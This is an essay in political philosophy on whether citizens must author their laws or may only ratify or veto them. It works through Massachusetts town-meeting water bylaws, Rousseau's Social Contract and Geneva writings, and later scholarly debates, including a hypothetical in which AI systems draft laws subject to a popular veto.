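# Democratic self-legislation: whether citizens must author their laws or may only refuse them

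## What it means for citizens to make their own laws

Democratic self-legislation is the view, in political philosophy, that people are free under law only if they are its authors. It is an answer to the old puzzle of how a law can bind people who remain free. People who disobey a law can be fined or imprisoned whether or not they agreed with it, yet the citizens of a democracy usually think of themselves as free.

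In May 2022 the residents of Dover, Massachusetts, voted at their town meeting to restrict water use in dry periods, according to the Town of Dover's *Water Restriction Bylaw*. The text they voted on, the Town of Dover's *Water Use Restrictions*, allows the selectmen (the elected board at the head of the town) to ban sprinklers during a shortage, and it covers private wells. A first offence brings a written warning, a second a $50 fine and every later one a $200 fine, and each day counts as a separate offence. Someone who ran a sprinkler on their own lawn for ten days during a ban, with water from their own well, would owe $1,650. If this person had voted against the rule, in what sense are they still free?

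One could reply that they are not, or that they have traded a little freedom for a reliable water supply. The philosophers of self-legislation wanted more than a fair trade. Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), looked for a form of association in which each member "may still obey himself alone, and remain as free as before". Put simply, the answer is that people stay free under law when they have made it themselves, because they are then constrained by their own decision and not by the will of a master.

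Three philosophers did most to develop this answer. Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave the classic statement: "The people, being subject to the laws, ought to be their author." Immanuel Kant reworked the idea in the 1780s and 1790s, first in his ethics and then in his philosophy of law. Jürgen Habermas gave it its most elaborate modern form in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He wanted citizens to be able to see themselves "as authors of the law to which they are subject as addressees" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*). An addressee is a person who has to obey the law.

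Kant's place in this democratic tradition is open to dispute. On standard readings of his legal philosophy, individual rights come first and democracy enters only when institutions are to be built. *Democratic Law in the State of Nature* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, explores the alternative that his idea of freedom has a democratic structure from the start. The tradition also continues in contemporary work. In *The Authorship Principle*, Reiter defines democracy as collective authorship of law and therefore argues that even elected representation separates citizens from the power to make law.

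### The stages of law-making

A book usually has one author, who picks the subject, writes the words, revises them and decides when to stop. With laws, different people do these things, so saying that citizens author their laws leaves open which parts of the work they must do themselves. According to the Secretary of the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Citizen's Guide to Town Meetings*, the work on a local rule in Massachusetts divides roughly as follows.

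| Stage | What it means for the water rule | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the subject | Deciding that water shortages need a rule at all | Selectmen, or voters by petition |
| Proposing | Putting a plan, such as sprinkler bans with fines, forward for a vote | Selectmen, or voters by petition |
| Drafting | Writing the exact words | Often the town's lawyer; petitioners can write their own |
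| Discussing | Arguing for and against | Any registered voter; others with permission |
| Amending | Changing the text before the vote, for instance by lowering the fine | The meeting |
| Deciding | Saying yes or no to the final text | The meeting |
| Revising or repealing | Changing the rule in later years, or dropping it | A later meeting |

"The meeting" can mean an open town meeting, in which every voter may vote on everything, or a representative town meeting, in which voters elect between 45 and 240 members and only those members vote on the town's business.

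Some of the decisions that shape a law come before the vote. A town meeting cannot validly act on a subject missing from its warrant, the published agenda. The selectmen issue the warrant, which makes them the agenda-setter, the body that decides which proposals come to a vote. Drafting matters at least as much. The Dover text permits watering a lawn with a hand-held hose and a nozzle but treats sprinklers and washing a car at home as nonessential. One clause extends the rule to private wells, and without it a resident using a private well could not be fined under the rule. Someone decided on that clause before the meeting opened, and the voters could change it only because they also had the power to amend.

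After the vote, the state's attorney general reviewed and approved the Dover rule before it took effect. In 2025 another Massachusetts town, Wellesley, had to revisit its own restrictions. The Town of Wellesley Department of Public Works' *Watering Restriction Bylaw Change* (2025) asked the town meeting to replace a schedule of three watering days a week with a single day during declared droughts, because the state's environmental agency now required it. The demand came from the state, the proposal from a town board, and the vote from the meeting. Whether the people of Wellesley authored the one-day limit depends on which of these stages one thinks counts as authorship. Rousseau had already noticed that voting can be separated from the other stages. He wrote that no one can take from citizens the right to vote on laws, but that governments take great care to keep proposing and discussing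 them for themselves.

### Ratification, blocking veto and initiative

Citizens may hold three distinct powers over a law, but writers on democracy often group them together as "a popular vote".

An initiative is the power to put a proposal to a binding vote. In a Massachusetts town, ten registered voters can do this for an annual meeting by signing a request. For a special meeting, one held outside the annual schedule, it takes 100 voters or a tenth of the electorate, whichever is fewer. The selectmen cannot refuse such a request. The Town of Truro's *Town Meeting* states that the board "must insert" such articles into the warrant. Ten Dover residents who wanted to exempt private wells could therefore put that question to a vote even if the whole board objected, though they might lose.

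Ratification is a vote that a proposal must pass to become law. Dover's May 2022 vote on the water rule was a ratification, though voters there also held other powers. National constitutions use ratification too, mostly for constitutional amendments. According to Bulmer's *Direct Democracy* (2017), about half of all countries require a referendum in some circumstances. Bulmer also notes that citizens usually have a narrow role in a referendum, accepting or rejecting a proposition that institutions put forward.

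A blocking veto is the power to stop a proposal that would otherwise become law. Bulmer calls a popular vote of this type a rejective or veto referendum. The Massachusetts General Court's *Enactments at town meetings; restrictions* provides for one in towns with a representative meeting. After the members adopt a by-law, it takes effect in seven days, not counting Sundays and holidays, unless 3 per cent of the town's registered voters sign a petition within that time to put the question to all the voters. A majority of those voting can then overturn the by-law, but only if the votes against it also amount to at least 20 per cent of registered voters.

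Ratification and a blocking veto both let people reject a rule, and they can give the same result when everybody takes part. They differ when people do nothing. Suppose a new water rule is proposed in a town with 10,000 registered voters, and nobody responds. Under ratification, the proposal gets no votes and fails, so the existing rule stays in force. Under the blocking veto, the proposal becomes law when the seven days for blocking it run out.

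Ratification and veto can still produce different results when some people do vote. Suppose opponents collect the 300 signatures they need, and 1,900 people then vote against the rule and 500 for it. A ratification vote by simple majority would have defeated the rule by nearly four to one. Under the Massachusetts veto the rule stands, because the statute requires 2,000 votes against it, so the 7,600 people who did not vote have in effect carried it.

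Under ratification, silence is certain to defeat a proposal only if everyone stays silent. If most people stay away and a few turn up, the few decide. According to the Secretary of the Commonwealth's guide, the quorum for an open meeting in some towns is zero, so one citizen can start the meeting and conduct business. In principle, one resident could ratify a water rule for everyone. A turnout requirement prevents this. Denmark, for example, accepts a constitutional change only if it wins a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 per cent of the electorate, so a citizen who stays at home makes the change harder to pass.

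The choice between ratification and a blocking veto mainly determines who has to make the effort. Under ratification, a law's supporters must find the votes, whereas under a blocking veto its opponents must notice the law, organise and act before the deadline. A blocking veto therefore counts silence as a yes, whether people agree, have not heard about the law, or are tired of voting.

### The people's veto and each person's veto

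The people as a body can hold either power to refuse, or each person can hold it separately. A collective veto lets the town's voters reject the water rule together, normally by majority, while an individual veto lets any one of them reject it. An individual veto is more than an exemption, because if the well owner had one and used it, the rule would fail for the whole town and every neighbour could keep sprinkling too.

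An individual veto seems to fit the original puzzle better, because the puzzle was about a person and nobody would live under a rule they had refused, but hardly any rule would pass. If each of 1,000 voters independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 4 in 100,000. Real objections cluster, so this figure is crude, but the veto would clearly make rules harder to pass. It would also give each person considerable power over everyone else, since anyone who liked the status quo could hold the rest to it. Rousseau required unanimity only for the compact that founds a state, and even there he held that those who refuse remain outside it without stopping the others.

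Supermajority rules lie between these extremes. Massachusetts towns need a two-thirds vote to take land by compulsory purchase, so any group of more than a third of those voting can block it. Rousseau recommended that the required majority be closer to unanimity for more serious questions.

A collective veto is workable, but the well owner still has only one vote among thousands and a fine to pay. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, describe the resulting doubt, shared by many contemporary philosophers, about whether citizens of a democracy are autonomous. The sceptics argue that we are autonomous when important features of our lives are up to us, whereas in a democracy each of us merely has a say in collective choices. Lovett and Zuehl think joint authorship can answer this doubt, which arises whether citizens write their laws or can only refuse them. In a town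 where voters propose, draft and amend every by-law, a citizen can still be outvoted and must then obey a rule they opposed. Any objection to a people that can only refuse laws must therefore rest on something other than the fact that individuals get outvoted.

### The test case

Suppose AI systems propose and draft every law, and citizens hold only a collective veto. Citizens cannot propose or amend laws, and if they refuse one, the status quo remains. Would a people in this veto-only role still author its own laws?

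In the town, a system that monitors the wells would detect a falling water level, decide that a rule was needed, and write one, including definitions and fines. Residents could discuss the draft as much as they liked, but someone who wanted the rule to exempt private wells could not put that version to a vote. They could only accept the draft, or refuse it and hope for a better one.

Citizens in the veto-only role also cannot start the repeal of a law, because repeal is a new decision that somebody has to propose. Some countries let citizens do this. In Italy, for example, a public petition can trigger a vote to repeal a law already in force, which Bulmer calls an abrogative referendum. If citizens in the veto-only role let the water rule through and regretted it a year later, they would have to wait until the systems proposed to drop it.

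The case has two versions, one for each way of refusing. In the ratification version, a draft becomes law only if citizens vote for it, so if they stopped voting, their old laws would stay in force. In the blocking-veto version, each draft becomes law after a fixed period unless enough citizens vote it down. New laws would then keep taking effect as fast as the systems produced them, even if nobody voted.

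## Rousseau's argument that obeying one's own law is freedom

Whether citizens who can only refuse laws still author them depends on why authorship should make anyone free. Rousseau's reason, given in *The Social Contract*, begins with dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau* describes the main concern of his work as preserving freedom while people increasingly depend on one another for what they need. Someone who needs a landlord's field, for example, may have to do as the landlord wishes. Rousseau thought people could no longer survive alone, so he looked for a kind of dependence that would leave nobody under another person's will.

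### The agreement that makes a people

Rousseau first rejects two other accounts of authority. He argues that superior force cannot create a duty to obey, because the duty would disappear as soon as the force did (book I, chapter 3). A contract of submission fails too, because people who hand over all their liberty have no claim left against their master, so the contract binds only one side (I.4). That leaves an agreement among equals, which must be unanimous because a majority has no right to bind a minority until everyone has accepted majority voting (I.5).

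In I.6 Rousseau argues that people must pool their strength to survive, but that pledging their strength and liberty is dangerous because each person also needs these to stay alive. His solution is that everyone surrenders all their rights to the whole community. He thinks this is safe because the terms are the same for everybody, so nobody gains by making them harsh. If people kept some rights back, each would want to be the judge in their own case, and the association would fall apart. Each person also acquires the same right over every other that they give up over themselves, so nobody ends up under any particular person. In II.4 he says that people give up only as much liberty and property as the community needs to control, but he then takes back most of this concession by making the sovereign the only judge of how much that is.

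The sovereign is the whole body of citizens when it makes law. Each citizen therefore helps to make the law as a member of the sovereign and obeys it as a subject. The general will is what citizens will as members of the people, for the common good. Rousseau distinguishes it from the "will of all", which is the sum of what they want privately (II.3). In a drought, every household might like to keep its sprinkler running while the neighbours turn theirs off. If everyone acted on that wish, the wells would run dry. As members of the town, the same people want the water to last, and this is their general will, even if some of them hope for an exemption.

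Rousseau connects law with freedom in I.8. He says that people who join a state lose their natural liberty, the liberty to take whatever they are strong enough to get. In return they gain secure property and civil liberty, which the general will limits. He adds that they gain moral liberty, because "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty", whereas acting on mere appetite is slavery. On this view, a person who resolves to stop drinking, and does stop, is freer than one who drinks whenever the urge comes. The idea is plausible for one person's resolution but harder to apply to a state, where thousands of other people also vote on the rule. It applies there only if the general will is each citizen's own will, and Rousseau spends much of the rest of his argument trying to show that it is.

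If freedom means living under one's own will, a people cannot give that will away. Rousseau therefore calls sovereignty inalienable (II.1), arguing that a people can transfer power but not will. It can say that it now wants what a certain ruler wants, but not that it will want whatever the ruler wants tomorrow. A people that simply promises to obey acquires a master and stops being a people. Rousseau does allow a ruler's commands to pass for the general will if the people is free to oppose them and stays silent.

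### Why a law must apply to everyone

For Rousseau a law must be general in its source and in its object (II.6), which means that it must come from the whole people and apply to the whole people, and must deal with kinds of action, never with a named person. A law can set up a monarchy but cannot choose the king. It can create privileges but cannot grant them to particular people, and it can set the conditions for entering a class but cannot name the members. Decisions about particular people are decrees, which are left to the government, the officials who carry out the laws.

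Requiring laws to be general provides much of the protection that a bill of rights provides in other theories. When citizens vote for all, each of them counts as one of the "all" (II.4), so anyone who votes to burden everyone also burdens themselves. Self-interest is therefore enough to protect citizens, provided that the rule applies to the people who vote for it. Generality also matters for inequality because, as Liberty Fund (2024) explains, Rousseau thought that the rich tend to dominate the poor, and that the poor keep their liberty only if everyone depends equally on the law.

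Suppose a town of 1,000 households is a state, and someone proposes banning sprinklers during droughts, with a $50 fine for households that use them. Voters who support the ban give up their own sprinklers for a safer water supply, and if the ban is needlessly strict, they suffer for it too. For Rousseau, the ban is a law if the assembly adopts it. Someone else then proposes that the Harpers, one of 50 households with private wells, must close theirs. This would not be a law even if the other 999 households all voted for it, because it splits the assembly into the Harpers and everyone else, and the Harpers would be obeying other people's will.

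A proposal to ban sprinklers only for households with private wells is a harder case. It names nobody, and in II.6 Rousseau expressly lets laws create classes, yet 950 households could vote for it without bearing any of the burden. In II.4 he is stricter and says the sovereign has no right to burden one subject more than another, which would rule out the proposal. Taken literally, it would also rule out much else, since even the general ban places no burden on people without a lawn. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (1989) is an exchange between Estlund, Waldron and colleagues in which the political scientist Bernard Grofman and the sociologist Scott Feld give the example of tax rules that look general but fit a single company. Generality protects citizens only as far as the burdens of a rule fall on those who vote for it, and careful wording cannot ensure that.

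### The outvoted citizen

Suppose the general sprinkler ban passes by 600 votes to 400. The 400 must obey a law they voted against, although Rousseau promised that they would obey only themselves. He answers (IV.2) that the assembly asks citizens whether a proposal agrees with the general will, not whether they like it, and each vote is an opinion on that question. When the count goes against a voter, it "proves neither more nor less than that I was mistaken". If the mistaken opinion had won, the voter would have done something other than what they willed, and they would have been unfree only in that case.

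People who lose a vote can still get what they want. Suppose ten walkers want to reach a mountain hut before dark but disagree about which path is shorter. They vote, and the losers follow the majority along the left-hand path. If that path is shorter, the losers get what they wanted, whereas winning would have put them on the longer path. The example works because the walkers share a goal, one path is in fact shorter, and the majority chose it. Rousseau needs the same conditions to hold for laws. He concedes that the majority must still have the qualities of the general will, and that otherwise nobody is free, whichever side they take.

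On procedural readings, the majority cannot be wrong about the general will, because the general will is whatever a properly conducted vote produces. Hatch (2024), in *A Shared Capacity Account of Rousseau's General Will*, discusses Gopal Sreenivasan's version, in which the question must be general, the result must apply equally to all, and all citizens must take part and think for themselves. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2011) also holds that the majority opinion constitutes the general will, so there is no independent standard by which it could be wrong. Outvoted citizens are then certainly mistaken, but their mistake is rather trivial, because they only mispredicted a vote. Someone who wrongly expects one candidate to win an election does not thereby want the other to win. The procedural reading also fits poorly with Rousseau's remark that the people is often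 deceived about its own good (II.3).

Epistemic readings treat the vote as evidence about a common good that exists independently of the vote. In 1988 Grofman and Feld supported this reading with a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and contemporary of Rousseau. Grofman, Owen and Feld list the theorem's assumptions in *13 theorems in search of truth*: one of two options is correct, voters judge independently and are equally likely to be right, and a simple majority decides. If each voter is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows.

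If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. This probability rises to 0.733 with nine voters and to about 0.98 with 101.

So the losers have a reason to doubt themselves, but its strength depends on the margin. Suppose nine such voters split eight to one, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds that the eight are right are then (0.6/0.4)⁷, or about 17 to 1. If the voters split five to four, the odds are only 3 to 2, which leaves the losers a 40 per cent chance of being right. The odds are the same when 1,001 voters split 501 to 500. "Proves" is therefore too strong, but the calculation supports Rousseau's advice to require larger majorities on graver questions.

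The philosopher Jeremy Waldron points to a more serious difficulty. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, the theorem implies that a majority is even more likely to be wrong. When 101 voters are each right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Condorcet himself thought prejudice could make people do worse than chance, especially in large assemblies. Rousseau gives little reason to assume that voters do better than chance. He calls the people a "blind multitude" that rarely knows what is good for it (II.6), and he brings in an outside lawgiver to help. Waldron hopes that discussion might make voters more competent. Discussion need not violate the independence assumption, because changing one's mind after a good argument is different from copying someone else's vote.

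The epistemic reading also explains Rousseau's hostility to factions. Grofman and Feld calculate that if five of the nine voters first take a majority vote among themselves and then vote as a bloc, the group's chance of being right falls from 0.733 to 0.683. The philosopher David Estlund thinks this calculation leaves out the main harm, which is that members of a faction vote on what is good for the faction, so their votes are no evidence about the common good. Estlund seems right, and the same point applies to a voter who thinks only about their own lawn.

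Even if the majority were always right about the common good, that would not explain why citizens must vote, because an equally reliable committee could decide for them and still give them what they will. Hatch argues that the general will is a shared capacity to decide, and so involves both an aim, the common good, and a procedure in which everyone takes part. If a couple agree about what is good for their household, but one of them replaces the television without telling the other, the couple did not decide to replace it, even if the purchase fits their shared view.

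Hatch argues that citizens who treat voting as a way of making up a collective mind do not settle their own will until the votes are counted, so the result is their decision even if they argued against it. Those who see the vote as a contest between private opinions have only what Hatch calls a "shareholder's freedom". Hatch's reading explains better than the others why everyone must vote, but it is very demanding for those who lose the vote. Hatch grants that merging wills in this way is, as Rousseau himself admitted, a task for a god.

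### "Forced to be free"

In a notorious sentence of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau writes that the whole body will compel anyone who refuses to obey, which means that each "will be forced to be free" (I.7). Critics have taken this as a licence for oppression. Benjamin Constant, a French liberal of the early nineteenth century, objected that a whole community can never wield power itself, because a few people have to wield it in everyone's name. He concluded that those who give themselves to all in fact give themselves to these few.

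In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin attacked a wider family of views that divide a person into a higher and a lower self, because rulers who claim to know what the higher self wants can coerce people and call it their freedom. Some introductions still explain Rousseau in roughly these terms. Oxford University Press's *Key thinker* likens the general will to a person's "better self", which others may make them follow if they are too stubborn to see their real interests. The libertarian encyclopedia entry *Rousseau, Jean-Jacques* places him among theorists of "positive liberty", which it explains as the idea that people may need encouragement or even coercion to be free.

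The best reply is to read the sentence in context. Rousseau is discussing free riders, who want the rights of citizens without the duties of subjects. The encyclopedia article *General Will* notes that readers pay less attention to the rest of the passage, where Rousseau explains that this condition secures each citizen against "all personal dependence". If nobody enforced the sprinkler ban, everyone's water would depend on the goodwill of the households with the largest lawns. The fine frees everyone, including the person who pays it, from depending on one another's goodwill. Rousseau also gives no ruler the authority to announce what citizens' better selves want. Only the assembled people can declare the general will, and only in laws that apply to everyone.

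This is a fairly good answer to Berlin. It only partly answers Constant, because officials still enforce the laws, and it does much less for a minority facing a hostile majority. Rousseau thinks the sovereign need give its subjects no guarantee, since a body cannot wish to hurt all its members (I.7). But a majority can wish to hurt some of them, as the 950 households might wish to burden the well owners, and the sovereign also judges which burdens are necessary. By Rousseau's own account, a majority that has stopped aiming at the common good no longer makes anyone free, but his argument provides no court where the outvoted could show that this has happened.

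### Why nobody can vote on the people's behalf

Rousseau rejects representatives (III.15) because he holds that sovereignty is inalienable. He argues that a will is either the same will or a different one, so deputies cannot will for the people. They are only its stewards and cannot make final decisions, and "every law the people has not ratified in person is null and void". Rousseau thought the English were wrong to consider themselves free, because they were free only while electing their parliament.

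Rousseau holds that only the people can make the laws, but that they can and should appoint officials to carry them out. In III.1 he compares the state to a person walking towards something, who needs both the will to go there and feet that can make the journey. Legislation is the state's will, and carrying out the laws is its force.

Rousseau's ban on representatives could be read as a precaution against deputies who betray their voters. The philosopher Joshua Cohen reads it similarly, as a way to keep the people's sovereignty stable. Hatch replies that in II.1 Rousseau first says that nobody can transfer a will, and only afterwards adds that another person's will is unlikely to keep agreeing with the people's. On Hatch's reading, a parliament that always chose what the citizens would have chosen would still be deciding without them, like the partner who bought the television. Rousseau's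 later advice to Poland supports this reading. He accepted deputies there, but they had to vote as their constituents instructed, so they only reported a decision their constituents had made.

Rousseau requires citizens to ratify laws in person, and he doubts that they can still exercise their sovereignty unless the state is very small. He even grants that liberty may sometimes depend on slavery, since slaves' work helped free Greek citizens to assemble constantly. He does not relax the requirement for larger states, and concludes that very few nations have any laws.

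The standard does not require a new vote on every old law. As Hatch explains, Rousseau holds that an old law stays in force because the people could repeal it and have not done so, which lets their silence count as consent (III.11). This reasoning is harder to apply to citizens who can only veto laws, because they cannot start a repeal. Their silence about an old law might only mean that nobody had asked them.

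Rousseau requires citizens to will a new law themselves by voting in person, with the common good in view, on a matter that concerns them all. His argument so far does not require them to choose the law's subject or write its text. Citizens who ratify a law accept or reject a text already written, and the argument does not yet settle who must write it.

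## Whether Rousseau's people must write the laws or only approve them

Rousseau never settled who should write the laws that the people vote on. Some scholars conclude from his scattered remarks that the people must draft their own laws, and others that they need only vote yes or no. He made these remarks between 1755 and 1764 about three different situations: the founding of a new state, the ordinary business of an old one, and a quarrel in his native Geneva. These differences in date and situation explain some of the disagreement.

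### The lawgiver

The best-known evidence that approval is enough is the lawgiver, an outside expert who drafts a people's founding laws. In II.7 of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau argues that a new people cannot draft these laws itself, because it would already need the public spirit that good laws are meant to create. The ideal drafter would understand human passions without feeling them and would have nothing to gain from the result. Foreigners come closer to this ideal than most, and Rousseau notes that Greek towns usually had foreigners draft their laws. Lycurgus, the legendary lawgiver of Sparta, gave up the throne before he began.

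Rousseau gives the lawgiver no right to enact anything, because only the general will can bind citizens, and nobody can be sure a private person's will agrees with it until the people have voted freely. His example is the decemvirs, ten men whom Rome appointed in the fifth century BC to write down its laws. They told the Romans that no proposal could become law without the people's consent, and urged them to be "authors of the laws" that would make them happy. The Romans could thus be authors of laws that ten other men had written. This is the closest Rousseau comes to saying that ratification is enough for authorship.

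Rousseau leaves out a part of the story that complicates his example. The Roman historian Livy reports that the decemvirs also asked citizens to discuss the draft and suggest corrections, and that they revised it before the vote.

The lawgiver's job is also temporary. Rousseau says that the office sets up the republic but has no place in its constitution, and he thinks Rome nearly perished when it gave sovereign power to those who drafted its laws. Someone who drafts a founding code and leaves has much less power over the people than someone who can redraft their laws every year. The lawgiver's role therefore shows that, for Rousseau, a people can author a founding code it did not write, but not that it could leave all later drafting to a permanent body.

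The approval itself is also a problem, because Rousseau thinks ordinary people would not understand the lawgiver's reasons, so the lawgiver has to present the laws as the work of the gods. He still calls the vote free, but it is hard to see how freely people can refuse a text they believe a god dictated. He adds that tricks create only a passing bond and that wisdom is needed to make it last. That may explain why good laws endure, but it does not show that the people who first approved them knew what they were choosing.

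### Who may propose a new law

Once the state exists, somebody has to propose further laws. In the Dedication of his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755, in *The Social Contract & Discourses*), Rousseau describes the republic in which he would have liked to be born. All its citizens share the right of legislation, but only the magistrates may propose laws, to prevent the kind of dangerous innovations he blames for the ruin of Athens. He wants the magistrates to propose rarely and the people to be slow to consent, so that the laws have time to grow old and respected.

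Rousseau addressed the Dedication to the Republic of Geneva and filled it with praise for the city's magistrates, so some of this may be flattery. But he still worried about constant innovation nine years later, when he had no wish to flatter them.

*The Social Contract* gives a different impression. In IV.1 Rousseau describes a healthy state that needs few laws, where the first person to propose a new one merely says what everyone has already felt. He does not say that this person must hold office. He ends the chapter by remarking that governments reserve the rights to propose and discuss laws for themselves, and he also lists the rights to give an opinion and to divide. To divide a proposal is to vote on its parts separately, so a town with this right could accept a sprinkler ban but reject the clause that extends it to private wells. Rousseau then drops the subject, saying it would need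 its own treatise.

The remark sounds disapproving, especially since Rousseau treats every government as likely to encroach on the people's power. Still, he describes only voting as a right that nobody can take away. Someone who thinks the people must draft their own laws can find encouragement in this chapter, but Rousseau does not make that claim there.

### Silence and the power to prevent

Rousseau concedes that rulers' commands can pass for the general will when the people are free to oppose them but stay silent (II.1). Whether this means the people need only a veto depends largely on what it takes to be free to oppose a command.

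Suppose a town's selectmen ban sprinklers on their own authority, and nobody objects. If the residents could call a meeting and overturn the ban, their silence would be some evidence that they accept it. If only the selectmen could call a meeting, the residents would have no effective way to object, and their silence would be very little evidence of acceptance. Rousseau's argument from silence therefore seems to require that the people can meet and raise the matter themselves.

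Rousseau also probably did not mean his argument about silence to cover new laws. In II.1 he is discussing the commands of rulers, and in III.11 he is discussing old laws that the people could repeal. He requires the people to ratify new laws in person (III.15). On the most natural reading, silence can keep a law in force but cannot create one, which counts against the blocking veto.

Rousseau's account of the tribunate (IV.5) supports the same conclusion. The tribunes of ancient Rome protected the common people and could veto the acts of other officials. Rousseau uses "tribunate" more widely, for any special body that guards the laws and keeps the parts of the state in balance. He thinks it should have no share in legislative or executive power, and that this makes it stronger, because "while it can do nothing, it can prevent anything from being done". He also thinks that a tribunate with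 even slightly too much strength could overturn the state, and he recommends that it not sit permanently.

So Rousseau knew of an institution that had only the power to prevent, thought it formidable, and kept it out of the legislature. This is limited evidence about citizens, because tribunes are officials and not the assembled people. Citizens can also turn a proposal into law by ratifying it, which a tribune cannot do. The passage is therefore better evidence against a power only to block laws than against ratification.

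### Geneva's sovereign assembly

Rousseau had to apply these ideas to a real constitution after 1762, when Geneva's government condemned *The Social Contract*, had it burned and ordered his arrest. The government rejected citizens' protests, and Jean-Robert Tronchin, the city's chief prosecutor, defended it in public letters. Rousseau replied in 1764 with his *Letters from the Mountain*, whose French text is on rousseauonline.ch.

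Geneva's sovereign was the General Council, the assembly of all its citizens. It voted on new laws and taxes and elected four syndics, the chief magistrates, each year. The Small Council, 25 men who usually served for life, did the daily work of government. The Council of Two Hundred stood between the two. The Small Council chose the members of the Two Hundred, who chose the members of the Small Council. No proposal could reach the General Council until the Small Council and then the Two Hundred had approved it.

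Most people in Geneva were excluded even from the General Council. Dorina Verli's *Reforming Democracy* (2018) cites an estimate of 1,500 citizens among 18,500 inhabitants, or about 8 per cent. Women could not vote, and neither could the many residents whom the law classed as immigrants or immigrants' descendants. Rousseau put the usual attendance at between 800 and 900, and recalled a meeting in 1754 with fewer than 700. When he called the people of Geneva sovereign, he meant only the citizens. Everyone else had to obey laws they had neither written nor approved, so they were not the laws' authors on any reading of his theory.

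On paper these citizens were very powerful and could even change any article of the constitutional settlement that foreign mediators had arranged in 1738. But in the seventh Letter Rousseau complains that they could act only when the magistrates pleased and speak only when the magistrates questioned them. He calls them sovereign for four hours a year and subjects for the rest of their lives. The Genevans could only vote, which Rousseau distinguishes in a footnote from deliberating (weighing the arguments) and opining (giving one's view with reasons). French speakers tended to confuse the three.

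Rousseau grants that a large assembly wastes time and risks doing something foolish if everyone may propose whatever they like. But he objects that Geneva had guarded against this by making the assembly depend on the people who would have liked to abolish it. He points out that England's Parliament had more than 700 members, all with the right to speak, and still got through its business.

He also explains why the power to refuse gave the Genevans so little control. A refusal puts pressure on a government only if the government needs something it does not already have, and the Small Council could usually manage without the people's agreement. The people had no right to abolish taxes that dated from before 1714, and public revenue was enough to run the state without new ones. If they refused a new law, the Small Council could get what it wanted by stretching the old ones. If they rejected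 every candidate for syndic, it could govern without syndics.

### The right of representation

The quarrel was over the citizens' "right of representation", which in Geneva meant the right to submit formal complaints and proposals to the magistrates. The Small Council claimed a "negative right" to reject these and so keep them from reaching the General Council. Tronchin defended this claim.

In the eighth Letter, Rousseau accepts that the Small Council may refuse to take citizens' proposals to change the law any further. He thinks that Geneva's constitution is settled and that a small republic usually risks more from a new law than it can gain. But when citizens complain that the magistrates have broken an existing law, the Small Council would be judging its own case, so the General Council must decide if the Small Council will not put things right.

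Rousseau suggests two ways to handle citizens' complaints. The citizens' militia companies could meet separately, vote on whether to support a complaint, and send deputies whose numbers would show how much support it had. Alternatively, the General Council could meet at regular intervals, solely to hear complaints that had arisen since the last meeting. He remarks that such meetings would be unnecessary if the magistrates obeyed the law.

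In the ninth Letter, Rousseau goes further and calls the government's exclusive right to initiate laws "very reasonable". His reason, quoted in McKay (2023), *Plebiscites, Referendums, and Ballot Initiatives as Institutions of Popular Sovereignty*, is that a democratic constitution could hardly survive if each of its members could always set the legislative power in motion.

This seems at first to conflict with Rousseau's complaint in the seventh Letter that only the magistrates could propose anything, but the eighth Letter suggests how the two fit together. In it he says that two rules had been enough to keep the General Council completely dependent: only the Small Council could call it, and only proposals that the Small Council approved could come before it. He also says that the right of representation, properly understood, made Geneva's government the best that had ever existed, despite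 its faults. He seems willing to let the government control proposals for new laws as long as citizens can hold it to the existing ones without its permission.

The Letters are polemical, which makes them awkward evidence for a general theory. Rousseau was defending citizens who mostly claimed old rights, and a demand that anyone should be able to propose laws would have helped Tronchin portray them as dangerous. In *Founding and Re-Founding*, Hill (2015) explains Rousseau's caution on more principled grounds, arguing that he had one set of principles for founding a people and another for repairing an established state, where customs are fixed and large changes are risky. On this view, the Letters should be read as prudent advice for an old republic rather than as a commentary on *The Social Contract*.

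Hill's distinction fits well with Rousseau's warnings about innovation in the eighth Letter. But in the sixth Letter Rousseau says he took Geneva's constitution as his model for political institutions. He had a motive to exaggerate, because he was defending himself against the charge that his book attacked all governments. Even so, the remark makes it hard to disregard the Letters entirely when interpreting the book.

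### Framers or gatekeepers

Two political scientists argued over this evidence in the *American Political Science Review*. In *Rousseau on Agenda-Setting and Majority Rule* (2003), Ethan Putterman challenged critics who think Rousseau secretly gives power to an elite that sets the agenda and leaves a passive majority to applaud. Putterman agreed that Rousseau lets representatives initiate laws, but denied that this undermines the people's sovereignty or reduces their part to acclamation.

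John T. Scott replied in 2005 that only the people may draft laws, and that Rousseau never positively argues that magistrates or anyone else may propose them. Verli notes that Scott conceded that the passage in the ninth Letter was the strongest evidence against this view.

Putterman (2005), in *Rousseau on the People as Legislative Gatekeepers, Not Framers*, argued that Rousseau requires laws to reflect the people's will but does not require the people to write them. On this reading, self-legislation is a kind of "gatekeeping", in which the majority's freedom to check the drafters matters more than control of the agenda.

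Scott is right that *The Social Contract* never gives the government an exclusive right to propose ordinary laws, but it does not give ordinary citizens a definite right to draft them either, so the text does not settle the matter. Putterman can explain the story of the decemvirs and the ninth Letter more easily than Scott can. The weakness of the gatekeeping view is that citizens can accept or reject proposals but have no influence over which ones reach them. In Geneva the Small Council could keep a popular proposal away from the assembly for ever, and the citizens' power to reject other proposals would not have helped.

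Putterman, the leading defender of the approval reading, partly allows for this in a reply. Putterman amends the earlier argument that the sovereign is barred from legislating, and grants the people a right to take part when others set the agenda, which gives citizens more than a veto.

Other scholars find a different remedy for citizens who cannot get their proposals onto the agenda. Joshua Cohen, whose work Verli discusses, regards the government's control of proposals as an initial review of their merits. The people can replace a government that will not propose the laws they want. Spector (2024), in *Rousseau's Case against Democracy*, likewise holds that the people properly participate by ratifying laws, and that they should be able to dismiss their officials whenever they please.

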